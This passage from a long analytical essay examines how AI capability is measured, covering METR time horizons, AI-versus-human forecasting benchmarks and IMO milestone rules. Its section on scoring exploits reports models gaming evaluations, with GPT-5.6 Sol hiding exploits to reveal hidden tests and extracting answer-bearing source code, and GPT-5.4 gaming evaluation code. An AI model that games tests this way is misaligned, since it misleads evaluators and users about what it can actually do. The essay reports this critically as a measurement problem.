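That reversal is in the published numbers, but it is weak evidence that the two models had different strengths. The 95% confidence intervals for their 50% horizons ran from 48 to 235 minutes for Grok 4 and from 48 to 165 minutes for o3. The data also may not support a separate slope for each model. In a March 2026 note on its assumptions, METR (2026) compared its usual curve with alternatives, including one with a single slope shared by every model. It tested each version on families of tasks left out of the fit,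 and the shared slope predicted best. Nguyen and Fithian also found that a shared slope beat separate slopes on 11 of their 12 measures.

If all models share a slope, each model's 80% horizon is the same fraction of its 50% horizon, so the choice of success rate can't change their ranking. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) examines a simple rule that would also keep the ranking fixed, in which an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of human work. Under that rule, every 80% horizon would be 32% of the 50% horizon. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, only 18% of its 50% horizon. Models may still differ in slope, but 228 tasks are apparently too few to measure the differences well, and I'd treat any swap between the 50% and 80% rankings as noise until a larger suite confirms it.

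### Why METR leads with 50%

The main argument for using a 50% success rate is that METR can estimate the 50% horizon best. Estimating the 80% horizon requires an accurate slope for the fitted curve as well as an accurate midpoint. When METR tried alternative curves for Claude Opus 4.6 in its note, the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of 2. One of the original paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026), called the 80% figure "kind of an afterthought" and pointed out that better performance on very hard tasks can lower it by making the fitted curve shallower.

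Horizons at stricter success rates are even harder to measure. The same author estimated that a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, with almost no faulty tasks among them. If 2% of tasks were broken, no model could reach 99% at any length, so every 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

A model's 50% horizon can fall even when its results strictly improve. METR altered Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours. The real model had failed a few very easy tasks, and the logistic curve could fit those failures only by becoming shallower, which moved its midpoint to longer tasks.

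"80% success" is also ambiguous. The reanalysis *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* separates success on a task of typical difficulty for its length from average success on a randomly chosen task of that length. The random-task horizon is shorter because hard tasks lower the average more than easy ones raise it. In a reply, METR's Thomas Kwa wrote that, for what was probably Claude Opus 4.5, the reanalysis gave 80% horizons of about 110 minutes for the typical task and 5 minutes for the random one, while METR's method gave 42 minutes. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model, but its random-task horizons were about twice as long as METR's. The two models' results probably differ because the reanalysis treated errors in estimated human times as real differences in difficulty. A bet on an 80% horizon would have to name the statistical method as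 well as the success rate.

A buyer may still need a success rate higher than 50%. Kwa, the author who called the 80% figure an afterthought, also wrote that some tasks aren't worth automating below 98% reliability.

### Runs that exploit the scoring

Some agents pass a task by cheating. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model hid exploits in intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and on another task it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating from this model than from any other public model on the same harness. METR published the model's 50% horizon under three rules.

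| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement. Counting exploits as successes is the hardest to defend, because an agent that steals the answer hasn't done the user's work. The choice between the other two is harder, because marking a cheating run as a failure understates what a model can do if it could have solved the task honestly, while leaving the run out overstates it if the model cheats mainly when it is stuck. In that case, the tasks it couldn't do disappear from the data. For Sol, leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, which explains the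 very wide interval.

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* placed Sol's 11.3 hours roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, Sol would appear far ahead of both. Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, an AI-generated news item, gave the earlier GPT-5.4 a horizon of 5.7 hours under the standard rule and 13 hours with exploits allowed. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, so allowing exploits moves GPT-5.4 from well behind it to slightly ahead.

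But these comparisons apply the lenient rule only to Sol. Opus 4.6's 12 hours comes from the standard rule, and that figure could also change if any exploits it used were counted as successes. Until both models are rescored under the same rule, the reversal is only a possibility. Sol would probably still lead, because it cheated much more.

### Which tasks and whose hours

In January 2026 METR replaced its original suite of 170 tasks with the current one, which has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14. METR (2026) lists 50% horizons on both suites for seven models, including these five.

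| Model | Old suite | New suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 min | 3.6 min | −57% |
| o3 | 94 min | 121 min | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 320 min | +11% |

All seven models kept their order, but the new suite reversed the verdict on whether o3 has a two-hour horizon. Its horizon is under two hours on the old suite and one minute over on the new one.

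Dropping tasks can have the same effect. About 15% of the suite is public, and an evaluator worried that models had seen those tasks in training could reasonably leave them out. For most models this changes the 50% horizon by 5 to 10%, but METR found that Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Its horizon is therefore longer than an eight-hour working day on the full suite but shorter on the private tasks alone. A few machine-learning tasks caused most of the drop, including one that Opus 4.5 never solved and Opus 4.6 always solved. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

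Token budgets matter for the same reason as the time and memory limits on coding tests. METR checks after each evaluation whether the model had enough tokens, because a model that runs out scores a failure, and this happens first on long tasks. A tight budget would lower the 50% horizon, but it could raise the 80% horizon by steepening the curve.

The human times are uncertain. METR's paid testers have about five years' experience on average and start each task without knowing the project, like a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the project, or a top engineer, would be faster. METR has measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks. It thinks that 80% of its estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length, and that correcting for such noise might lower the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though it couldn't rule out a reduction anywhere from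 0 to 60%.

Counting failed human attempts, by contrast, lengthens the horizons. METR ignores these attempts because people often gave up for reasons unrelated to difficulty, but a failure after six hours may be evidence that the task takes longer than six hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) counted them and got horizons 28 to 47% longer. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tested. This is expected, because multiplying every human time by the same factor multiplies every model's horizon by that factor, which leaves the ranking and the growth rate unchanged.

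The human baseline affects a model's time horizon far more if the required success rate is the human rate instead of a fixed 50%. The horizon is then the task length at which the model's success rate falls to that of people. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* gets the figure in its title, about 840,000 years, from METR's existing human results. If well-motivated people did about twice as well on the longest tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon by this definition would be 35.9 minutes. The definition is sensible, but the human and model success curves are almost parallel, so a small shift in one can move their crossing point a long way.

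### When a model reaches one month

Forecasters often ask when AI will reach a one-month horizon, which METR counts as 167 working hours. The original paper's trend pointed to 2030. The reanalysis of METR's data gives central dates for three trend shapes that fit the past about equally well.

| Trend | 50% success | 80%, typical task | 80%, random task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 | February 2029 | October 2030 |
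| Quadratic | November 2027 | February 2028 | January 2029 |
| Power law | January 2028 | April 2028 | June 2029 |

A question about reaching a one-month horizon "before 2029" would resolve yes for every date in the 50% column and no for every date in the random-task column. The intervals are wide (the one for the exponential 50% date runs from March 2028 to May 2029), but the random-task dates are clearly later. They depend on the disputed 80% estimates, so the true gap may be smaller.

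The start date of the fit matters about as much. On the new suite, METR found a doubling time of 196 days since 2019 (using old figures for the earliest models), 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Going from Opus 4.6's 12 hours to a one-month horizon of 167 hours takes 3.8 doublings. Counting from the model's release in early February 2026, AI would reach that horizon in February 2028, June 2027 or January 2027, respectively. A longer fit averages over more models but assumes that nothing fundamental has changed since GPT-2, while a shorter one detects a real acceleration sooner but is easier for two or three good releases to skew. *METR Time Horizons* estimates the recent pace at about tenfold a year, against threefold before 2024, and forecasts that it will slow again in 2026 or 2027.

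People also lose track of which fit a number came from. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes a doubling every four months to METR's original plot, which showed a doubling every seven months. The later figure, for models since 2023, is roughly four months.

Errors in human completion times affect these forecasts less. If time horizons double every 131 days and were 28 to 47% longer than measured, they would reach any threshold only about seven to ten weeks earlier. Kwa said of the project that the long-run slope mattered most, "not the exact time horizon of any particular model".

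### Past the end of the suite

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra already considered the forecast much too low. But the interval for the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so it included values both below and above Cotra's median.

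METR's task suite has no task longer than 30 hours. On 8 May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. A one-month horizon, or 167 hours, is about ten times that limit. A contract that paid out when METR published a figure above 167 hours would therefore have been hard to resolve by June, when Sol's horizon was either 11.3 hours or more than 270, depending on what counted as a pass.

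METR has since relied on other evidence to assess the strongest models. In November, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable answers, based mainly on one task, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and on information from Anthropic. Later that month, METR updated its time-horizon plot with much longer and more open-ended tasks. The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes these capabilities in its full title as "getting harder to measure". Models did worse on work that called for judgment. According to Newsroom America, AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

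Tasks from real workplaces may give much shorter horizons. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used a broader capability index to extrapolate METR's 80% trend to September 2026 and got 26.7 hours. That was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own internal work, which implies an estimate of about 12 minutes. The 80% requirement may exaggerate the gap. If a fifth of the jobs that employees hand to an agent are impossible as specified, even a perfect agent can't exceed 80% success at any task length. The same impossible jobs would reduce a 50% horizon much less.

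## AI against human forecasters

METR measures AI systems by how long people take to do the same work. Forecasting allows a more direct comparison, because people and AI systems can answer the same questions about the future and see who was closer. By late 2026 the results seemed to conflict. On 19 November, Alexander wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions. Twelve days later, Wilson reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) that ten professionals had finished ahead of the ten best bots in a Metaculus tournament. Much of the conflict comes from how the organizers score forecasts and whom they compare.

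### Scoring a forecast

The usual human standard is the *superforecaster*, a person with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which for one question is

$$(p-o)^2.$$

Here $p$ is the forecaster's probability, and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

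ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters, has converted Brier scores to a "Brier Index" since March 2026. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, defines the index as $100(1-\sqrt{\text{Brier score}})$. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 50, and a perfect forecaster scores 100. When the index was introduced, superforecasters scored 70.6 overall and the best AI systems scored 67.9.

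The conversion keeps forecasters in the same order, but the index, unlike the Brier score, can reward them for overstating their confidence. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, the best answer is 70%, with an expected score of 0.21, compared with 0.30 for answering 100%. On a single question, though, the index is 100 minus the error in percentage points, so the forecaster can expect 70 points from answering 100% but only 58 from answering 70%. A reader pointed this out, and the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, agreed but explained that the ranking isn't affected.

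### How ForecastBench compares answers to different questions

Each round of ForecastBench has 500 questions. Half are *dataset questions*, which a program generates from data series such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. The other half are *market questions* from forecasting platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus, where a market or crowd has already put a probability on the event. (I will call that probability the price, would be the usual shortcut; here "price" covers both kinds.)

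The human forecasts are much older than most of the AI forecasts. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that 39 superforecasters answered one set of questions on 21 July 2024, and that 57 of the market questions in that set have since resolved. AI entries have answered up to 3,076 resolved market questions from 33 rounds, none of which are among the humans' 57.

Because some questions are harder than others, ForecastBench subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the Brier score. For market questions on its main board, the difficulty is the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due. A forecaster's adjusted score is therefore the average of

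$$(p-o)^2-(m-o)^2,$$

where $m$ is that price. A negative number means the forecaster beat the market. The superforecasters' raw Brier score was 0.0830, and the market's score on the same questions was 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173.

This adjustment can reverse a verdict. On 3,175 resolved questions from the wider pool, the market's Brier score was 0.0767. A program that only repeated the market's due-date price on those questions would have a better raw score than the superforecasters, even though the superforecasters clearly beat the market on their own, harder set. The adjusted score is therefore more defensible here.

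The result also depends on which of two boards is used. The *preliminary board* scores only dataset questions, and a new entry can appear on it after about ten days. The *tournament board* takes 50 days and scores both dataset and market questions, giving the two types equal weight in an overall score. The superforecasters have 521 resolved dataset questions and only 57 resolved market questions, so each market question counts about nine times as much as each dataset question in their overall score.

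Under an earlier rule, described in the slides for *ForecastBench* (2025), the benchmark scored an unresolved market question against the crowd's current forecast and switched to the real outcome once it was known. If the crowd stayed at 36%, then until the question resolved, a forecaster who had copied 36% would have had a perfect score and one who had answered 5% would have been penalized, even if the event later failed to happen.

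### The July 2026 finding of likely parity

In October 2025, superforecasters still led the tournament leaderboard with an adjusted Brier score of 0.081, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025). The institute changed its assessment the following July, in a reply to Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026). The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported different leaders for different question sets.

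| Comparison, July 2026 | Result |
|---|---|
| Tournament board, overall | Several AI entries statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters |
| Tournament board, market questions | Cassi AI's system above superforecasters |
| Preliminary board (dataset questions) | 17 AI entries above superforecasters |

Cassi's system splits a question into smaller ones, searches for current information, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to produce the final answer. In the overall comparison with superforecasters, its one-sided p-value was 0.41. If the two were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the tested direction 41% of the time. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI entries and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind.

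None of these results comes close to the usual cut-off of 0.05, but that doesn't prove that the AI systems are equally accurate, because a small or noisy test can miss a real difference. The cut-off also matters, since at 0.2 only Cassi's system would still count as indistinguishable. The Forecasting Research Institute warned that its comparison with the 2024 forecasts becomes less reliable over time, that new resolutions could shift the results, and that the overlapping confidence intervals fit parity better than an AI lead.

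Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* noted that four Google DeepMind models were above the superforecaster median on the preliminary board in March 2026, but only one remained above it in April, after more questions had resolved. By July, 17 entries were above it. The 17 are harder to dismiss as noise than the original four, but the board still leaves out market questions.

### Good Judgment's objections

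Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts to governments and companies, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but its objections are specific enough to check. In July, its *Not So Fast* criticized the institute for comparing steadily improving AI systems with human forecasts from two years earlier.

The age of the human forecasts weakens the comparison, but it doesn't necessarily favor AI. The adjustment for market questions assumes that beating the market by a given amount is equally hard in 2024 and 2026. If markets have become more accurate since 2024, perhaps because AI systems now trade on them, today's entries have a harder task than the superforecasters did, and the comparison would favor the humans. If superforecasters have improved, or new questions suit AI better, it would favor AI.

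Good Judgment also objects that the superforecasters worked mostly alone, with little chance to update their forecasts, while research on superforecasting finds that teams do better. By its account, about eight people forecast each question on average, whereas one of its own basic projects would use at least 16 and a structured way to combine their forecasts. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's October 2025 announcement made the opposite complaint, that comparing a single model with the median of a crowd was unfair. Both objections make sense, because the median of people working separately is usually harder to beat than one typical member but easier to beat than a team that shares evidence. "AI matches superforecasters" could mean that it matches a typical individual, the median of a group working separately, or a team.

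Another objection is to the choice of questions. The institute considers market questions the better test of judgment about unusual events, but two of its examples ask whether Messi will outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record. A forecaster can answer both largely from past statistics. Good Judgment would prefer questions from people who have decisions to make.

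In a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions since November 2024, an AI system did about as well as the market and mostly relied on market-based trackers. Good Judgment says its superforecasters beat the market. Before the September 2025 meeting, they put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI dipped below 90%. The Federal Reserve did cut rates, but certainty improved the Brier score only slightly, from 0.0064 for a 92% forecast to zero for a 100% forecast. The test covers a narrow subject and few events, since the Federal Reserve makes about eight scheduled decisions a year.

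### The price in the prompt and the price in the score

Good Judgment's strongest objection is that AI systems may be copying market prices. The institute itself had found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. On 26 of 122 questions, the model submitted exactly the price it had been given.

Copying the market price should score zero on the adjusted scale. But ForecastBench's prompt gives the price from the day it builds the question set, while its scoring uses the price from the day forecasts are due, ten days later. As with the trading accounts, the choice between the two can change the verdict. Dominus calculated what a forecaster would score by repeating each price.

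ForecastBench turns an adjusted market score $a$ into an index with

$$100\left(1-\sqrt{a+C}\right),$$

where $C$ is the average difficulty of the market questions in the pool. On 11 August 2026, $C$ was 0.0769. Repeating the due-date price gives $a=0$. The older price is less accurate by about 0.0076, so repeating it gives $a=0.0076$.

| Price repeated | Brier score | Index | Entries at or below this index |
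|---|---|---|---|
| In the prompt | 0.0843 | 70.93 | 204 of 273 |
| On the due date, ten days newer | 0.0767 | 72.26 | 239 of 273 |

So whether 35 entries "beat the market" depends on which price they are compared with. They did better than someone who copied the older price in the prompt, but no better than someone who copied the price on the due date.

The older price is the right comparison for an AI system that sees only the prompt, because the system couldn't have known the newer one. The institute told Dominus that it uses the due-date price because entries on the tournament board have tools. An entry that can search the web may be able to find and copy the live price. Dominus's claim that copying can't reach the higher line therefore holds only for forecasters who can't look up the price. An entry between the two lines may have added some judgment to an old price, or it may have copied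 a slightly newer one. Readers can't tell which from the scores, and outside teams don't publish their prompts.

The superforecasters also saw the older price on all 90 market questions in their set, and one called a price of 36% "about right". In August they scored 75.6 on the index and Cassi's system scored 76.6, both well above either line. The choice of price therefore doesn't affect which of them ranks higher at the top of the column, but it changes the verdict on many entries further down.

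Whether a model gets a price at all matters far more. ForecastBench runs its own models on the same questions with and without the price, and Dominus found that the price improved the index by a median of 15.66 points per run. The models scored 51.5 without it, barely better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it, still below the 70.93 they would have scored by just repeating the price.

### How many entries beat the market

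Dominus also tested each of 527 entries against the market by resampling its questions 2,000 times. After correcting for the number of tests, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none were significantly better. The test uses the adjusted score, whose zero point is the due-date price, although Dominus describes the result as losing to the older price that the forecasters had been shown. Against that older price, every entry would do better by roughly 0.0076 on average, so somewhat fewer than 442 would probably be significantly worse.

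Before the correction, only two entries clearly beat the market.

| Entry | Adjusted score | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassi's system of 10 May 2026 | −0.0220 | −0.0403 to −0.0055 | 0.004 |
| Superforecaster median | −0.0173 | −0.0354 to −0.0016 | 0.017 |

A correction is needed because 527 tests will produce some lucky winners. Dominus estimates that about 90 entries could plausibly be level with the market, and that chance alone would make about two of them look like winners. Dominus used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the p-values and keeps the $k$ smallest if the $k$th is no larger than $0.05k/527$, and applied it separately to winners and losers. With only two candidates among the winners, a p-value would have to be below about 0.0002 to pass, but 2,000 resamples can't produce a value below 0.0005, so neither could pass.

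Applying the procedure to winners and losers together would very probably reverse the verdict on both entries. Hundreds of clear losers would raise the cut-off to about 0.04, and both entries would pass even with their p-values doubled to make them two-sided. I would still trust the procedure more when applied to winners and losers separately, though this is arguable.

The joint version limits false findings to about 5% of *all* findings, or roughly 22 out of 440, so two wrongly identified winners could easily fall within that limit when so many losers are correctly identified.

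Dominus argues that the two uncorrected results deserve attention anyway, because others had singled out these entries before the analysis. This argument works better for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's reference group from the beginning. Cassi's system was singled out in July because it had the top score on market questions, so its p-value is open to the winner's curse, which also affects leading coding agents. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a forecaster who expected that, with enough AI entries, one would eventually beat the humans by chance.

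### Why the humans' index fell

The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 by August, although they had made no new forecasts. Their adjusted score was still −0.0173, but the market had done worse on the questions added since April, which raised $C$ by 37%.

| | 9 April | 10–11 August |
|---|---|---|
| Average difficulty, $C$ | 0.0561 | 0.0769 |
| Index for repeating the due-date price | 76.31 | 72.26 |
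| Superforecasters' index | 80.3 | 75.6 |
| Cassi's August adjusted score, as an index | 81.5 | 76.6 |

The last row applies each date's $C$ to the same adjusted score, which shows why an index from April shouldn't be compared with one from August. Cassi is about one point ahead of the superforecasters on either date's scale, even though its 76.6 is lower than their old 80.3.

A larger $C$ also narrows gaps, because of the square root. In April, Good Judgment calculated from indexes of 75.8 for the nearest AI system and 80.3 for the superforecasters that the AI's error on market questions was about 50% larger. With August's $C$ and the same adjusted scores, it would be only about 33% larger. The comparison was correct in April, but the 50% figure partly depends on the pool of questions.

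The adjustment could still be unfair if beating the market is easier on some questions than others. Dominus found that the average entry does best against the market when the price is close to 50%. But this pattern is much weaker among strong forecasters, and correcting for the humans' mix of questions moved the humans' score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179. That change of 0.0006 is a small fraction of the 0.0047 gap between the humans and Cassi, which is itself small compared with the confidence intervals.

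The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026, along with updated dataset questions. New human forecasts would address the two-year gap, but the index would still change whenever $C$ changed, and the two market prices would still differ.

### Ten professionals against ten bots, or 274

Metaculus's FutureEval tournament avoids the old human baseline by giving people and bots the same new questions. According to *FutureEval Spring Results*, ten professionals, called Pros, had three days for each question and could read one another's forecasts and comments. Bots had the last hour and a half and couldn't see the Pros' answers. Sharing forecasts and comments gave the Pros some of the teamwork that Good Judgment wanted, although Metaculus chose the Pros itself and didn't use Good Judgment's forecasters.

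Metaculus combines each side into a team, using the median for yes-or-no questions. If the event happens, the bot team scores

$$100\ln\left(\frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{Pros}}}\right).$$

If the bots give an event a 66% chance and the Pros give it 60%, the bots gain 9.5 points when it happens. When it doesn't, the formula uses the probabilities of "no", 34% and 40%, and the bots lose 16.3 points.

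In summer 2026, the Pro team beat a team of the top ten bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. That lead is like giving the actual outcome a probability of 50.13% instead of 50%. The two-sided p-value was 0.935, so the result is almost exactly what we would expect if the teams were equally good. Against a team of all 274 bots, the Pros won by 12.08 points per question, which is like giving the actual outcome 56.4% instead of 50%.

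These results differ because a median counts weak and strong bots equally. If the ten best bots put an event at 90% and the other 264 put it at 60%, the median of all 274 is 60%. The larger team fairly represents the whole field, but it is a poor measure of the best that AI can do, especially in a comparison with Pros, whom Metaculus picks for their record. Metaculus selects the ten bots by their results on *other* questions in the tournament, so luck on the shared questions doesn't decide which bots are included.

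The top ten bots aren't necessarily the best team. In the spring, the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pros. In Metaculus's comparison of team sizes, teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, and the team of four scored best. Choosing four after seeing that result would have been a mistake, because the differences among the smaller teams were mostly noise.

Another choice is whether to compare models or systems. In the spring, the best of the bots that Metaculus itself ran with a simple common prompt came 18th of 173. Metaculus' *FutureEval* estimates that a good harness helps about as much as nine months of progress in the model. A specialized company's system can therefore match the Pros before an ordinary chatbot does.

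### Questions won and points scored

The Pros' average lead in the spring was also small, at 1.25 points, with a 95% interval from 4.87 points ahead to 2.37 behind. Metaculus reported a one-sided p-value of 0.247 for the spring, which corresponds to about 0.49 in a two-sided test. The summer p-value of 0.935 is two-sided, so comparing the two published values exaggerates how much closer the contest became.

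Counting questions instead of points makes the Pros' lead much clearer, since they won 64% of the 99 spring questions. If the questions were independent and the teams equally likely to win each one, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time, so the lead is statistically significant by this measure. The average score was nearly level because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

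Averaging scores is a better way to judge probabilities than counting wins. Suppose events happen 95% of the time, and one team always answers 99% while the other always answers 95%. The overconfident team wins 95% of the questions by about 4 points each but loses the rest by about 161 points each, so it finishes about 4 points per question behind. There is no evidence that the Pros' wins came from overconfidence, but counting wins would have rewarded overconfidence if they had.

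The mix of question types also affects which side wins. In the spring, the bot team led by an average of 3.47 points on numeric questions but trailed by 2.51 on yes-or-no questions and 5.02 on multiple choice. At those averages, the bots would have led overall if numeric questions had made up more than about 45% of the total instead of 27%. Metaculus advises against reading much into these small samples, and the bots might have trailed on a different set of 27 numeric questions.

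### Total points, average points and the Metaculus Cup

Metaculus also ranks Pros and bots individually by adding up their "peer scores", which compare each forecaster with the others on the same question. In summer 2026, Pros took the first four places and six of the top ten. In the spring they took the first nine places, but that result depends on ranking by total score.

| Spring 2026 | Questions | Total | Average | Place by total | Place by average |
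|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro A | 99 | 2,505 | 25.30 | 1 | 1 |
| Pro D | 99 | 2,314 | 23.37 | 4 | 4 |
| Pro E | 99 | 2,269 | 22.91 | 5 | 7 |
| Pro I | 98 | 2,016 | 20.57 | 9 | 10 |
| GreeneiBot2 (bot) | 94 | 1,926 | 20.49 | 10 | 11 |
| Preseen-Chestnut (bot) | 71 | 1,644 | 23.16 | 15 | 5 |

The places by average cover only the 20 forecasters with the highest totals. By total, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot. By average, no more than four did, because Preseen-Chestnut moves up to fifth. (A bot outside the top 20 could have an even higher average.)

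Adding up peer scores treats a missed question as a zero, the score for average accuracy. This penalizes a good forecaster for skipping questions, but it also stops someone from winning with a few lucky answers. Averaging the scores removes the penalty but gives luck more influence. Preseen-Chestnut's 95% interval ran from 11.2 to 35.1, which includes every average in the table. A competition can reasonably use totals to encourage participation, but someone choosing a bot would want to know its average and why it missed 28 questions.

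The Metaculus Cup, a separate contest, gave a different impression that summer. Metaculus (2026) describes it as its most popular tournament for humans, in which bots may compete but can't win prizes. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reproduced the standings for 20 August.

| Place | Forecaster | Type | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | laertes | Bot | 660.6 |
| 2 | benshindel | Human | 620.6 |
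| 3 | Hippopotamus_bartholomeus | Human | 587.6 |
| 4 | cassi | Bot | 556.7 |
| 5 | manticAI | Bot | 533.0 |

Bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, called such results closer to an exhibition than a strict head-to-head test. The Cup was also still running in August, so the lead at that point doesn't show who won.

A bot could lead the Cup while Pros took the first four places in FutureEval because the questions and the people were different. The Cup is open to anyone, while FutureEval's humans are ten people with excellent records. The best of many bots can also finish ahead of every human in one contest even if most bots are worse than most serious human forecasters.

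Even within a single Cup, the choice of comparison group can reverse the verdict on whether a bot did better than most human participants. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that in the spring Cup, a Metaculus bot based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked 33rd among 1,130 humans, which put it in the top 3%. It also ranked 33rd among the 54 who forecast more than three-quarters of the questions, which put it in the bottom half. The smaller group is a better test of forecasting skill, since many of the others answered too few questions to build up a high score.

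### Conclusions that survive the scoring choices

The gap between the best bots and the best humans has narrowed a great deal. FutureEval has used much the same team comparison since 2024, although in early 2025 it simplified how it selects bots.

| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
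| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | not given |

The improvement after mid-2025 is far too large for noise to explain. ForecastBench and the individual FutureEval rankings moved in the same direction, so the conclusion holds whether one compares teams, individuals or a human median. The change between spring and summer 2026 is not statistically significant (p = 0.784).

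It is also safe to conclude that most ForecastBench entries add nothing to the market price, since this holds for 75% of them with the older price and 88% with the newer one.

Current results disagree about who is ahead. Humans lead in FutureEval on average points, questions won and individual rankings, but AI leads on ForecastBench's market questions and preliminary board, and a bot led the Cup in August. Whether the results show parity also depends on how it is defined. The spring interval supports parity if that means the teams' true averages are within 5 points of each other, but with a 4-point limit it doesn't rule out a larger lead for the Pros.

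## Milestone questions: gold medals, human-level AI and who writes the code

Forecasting contests average over many events, so one oddly resolved event rarely changes who wins. But a milestone question has only one answer, and a single clause in the resolution criteria can decide it. The clearest example is whether an AI has won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), because several groups wrote rules for resolving that question years before anyone could answer it.

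### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students. Contestants get three problems in each of two 4.5-hour sessions, and each problem is worth seven points. About 8% of contestants win gold, and the score they need changes from year to year.

Researchers who work on computer-checked proofs proposed the IMO Grand Challenge. Its preliminary rules give the AI each problem in Lean, a language in which a computer can check a proof, and require an answer in Lean. In 2021, two researchers on AI risk estimated the probability of much the same goal. Paul Christiano gave AI an 8% chance of gold by 2025, and Eliezer Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. Yudkowsky disliked the Grand Challenge's open-source rule, calling it a "foolish little real-world obstacle" that could prevent a yes resolution even if the capability existed. Christiano's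 detailed terms for settling the disagreement appear on the page of a play-money market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The AIMO Prize, a $10 million fund launched in 2023 to encourage open models, has a third set of rules.

| | Grand Challenge | Christiano's terms | AIMO Prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 4.5 hours per session | 4.5 hours per session | Set by an approved contest |
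| Language | Lean only | Lean or ordinary language | Ordinary language |
| Grader | Lean's proof checker | The company, if its grading is defensible | Expert panel |
| Public model | Open-source before the contest | Not required | Shared by the time of the award |

The Metaculus question *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) has been open since March 2021. Its criteria accept only the most recent IMO, and its title adds the open-source condition that Yudkowsky disliked.

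The first serious attempt came in 2024. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that the company's two systems solved four of the six problems perfectly and scored 28 points, one short of the 29 needed for gold. People had translated the problems into formal language by hand, and the systems took up to three days on some of them.

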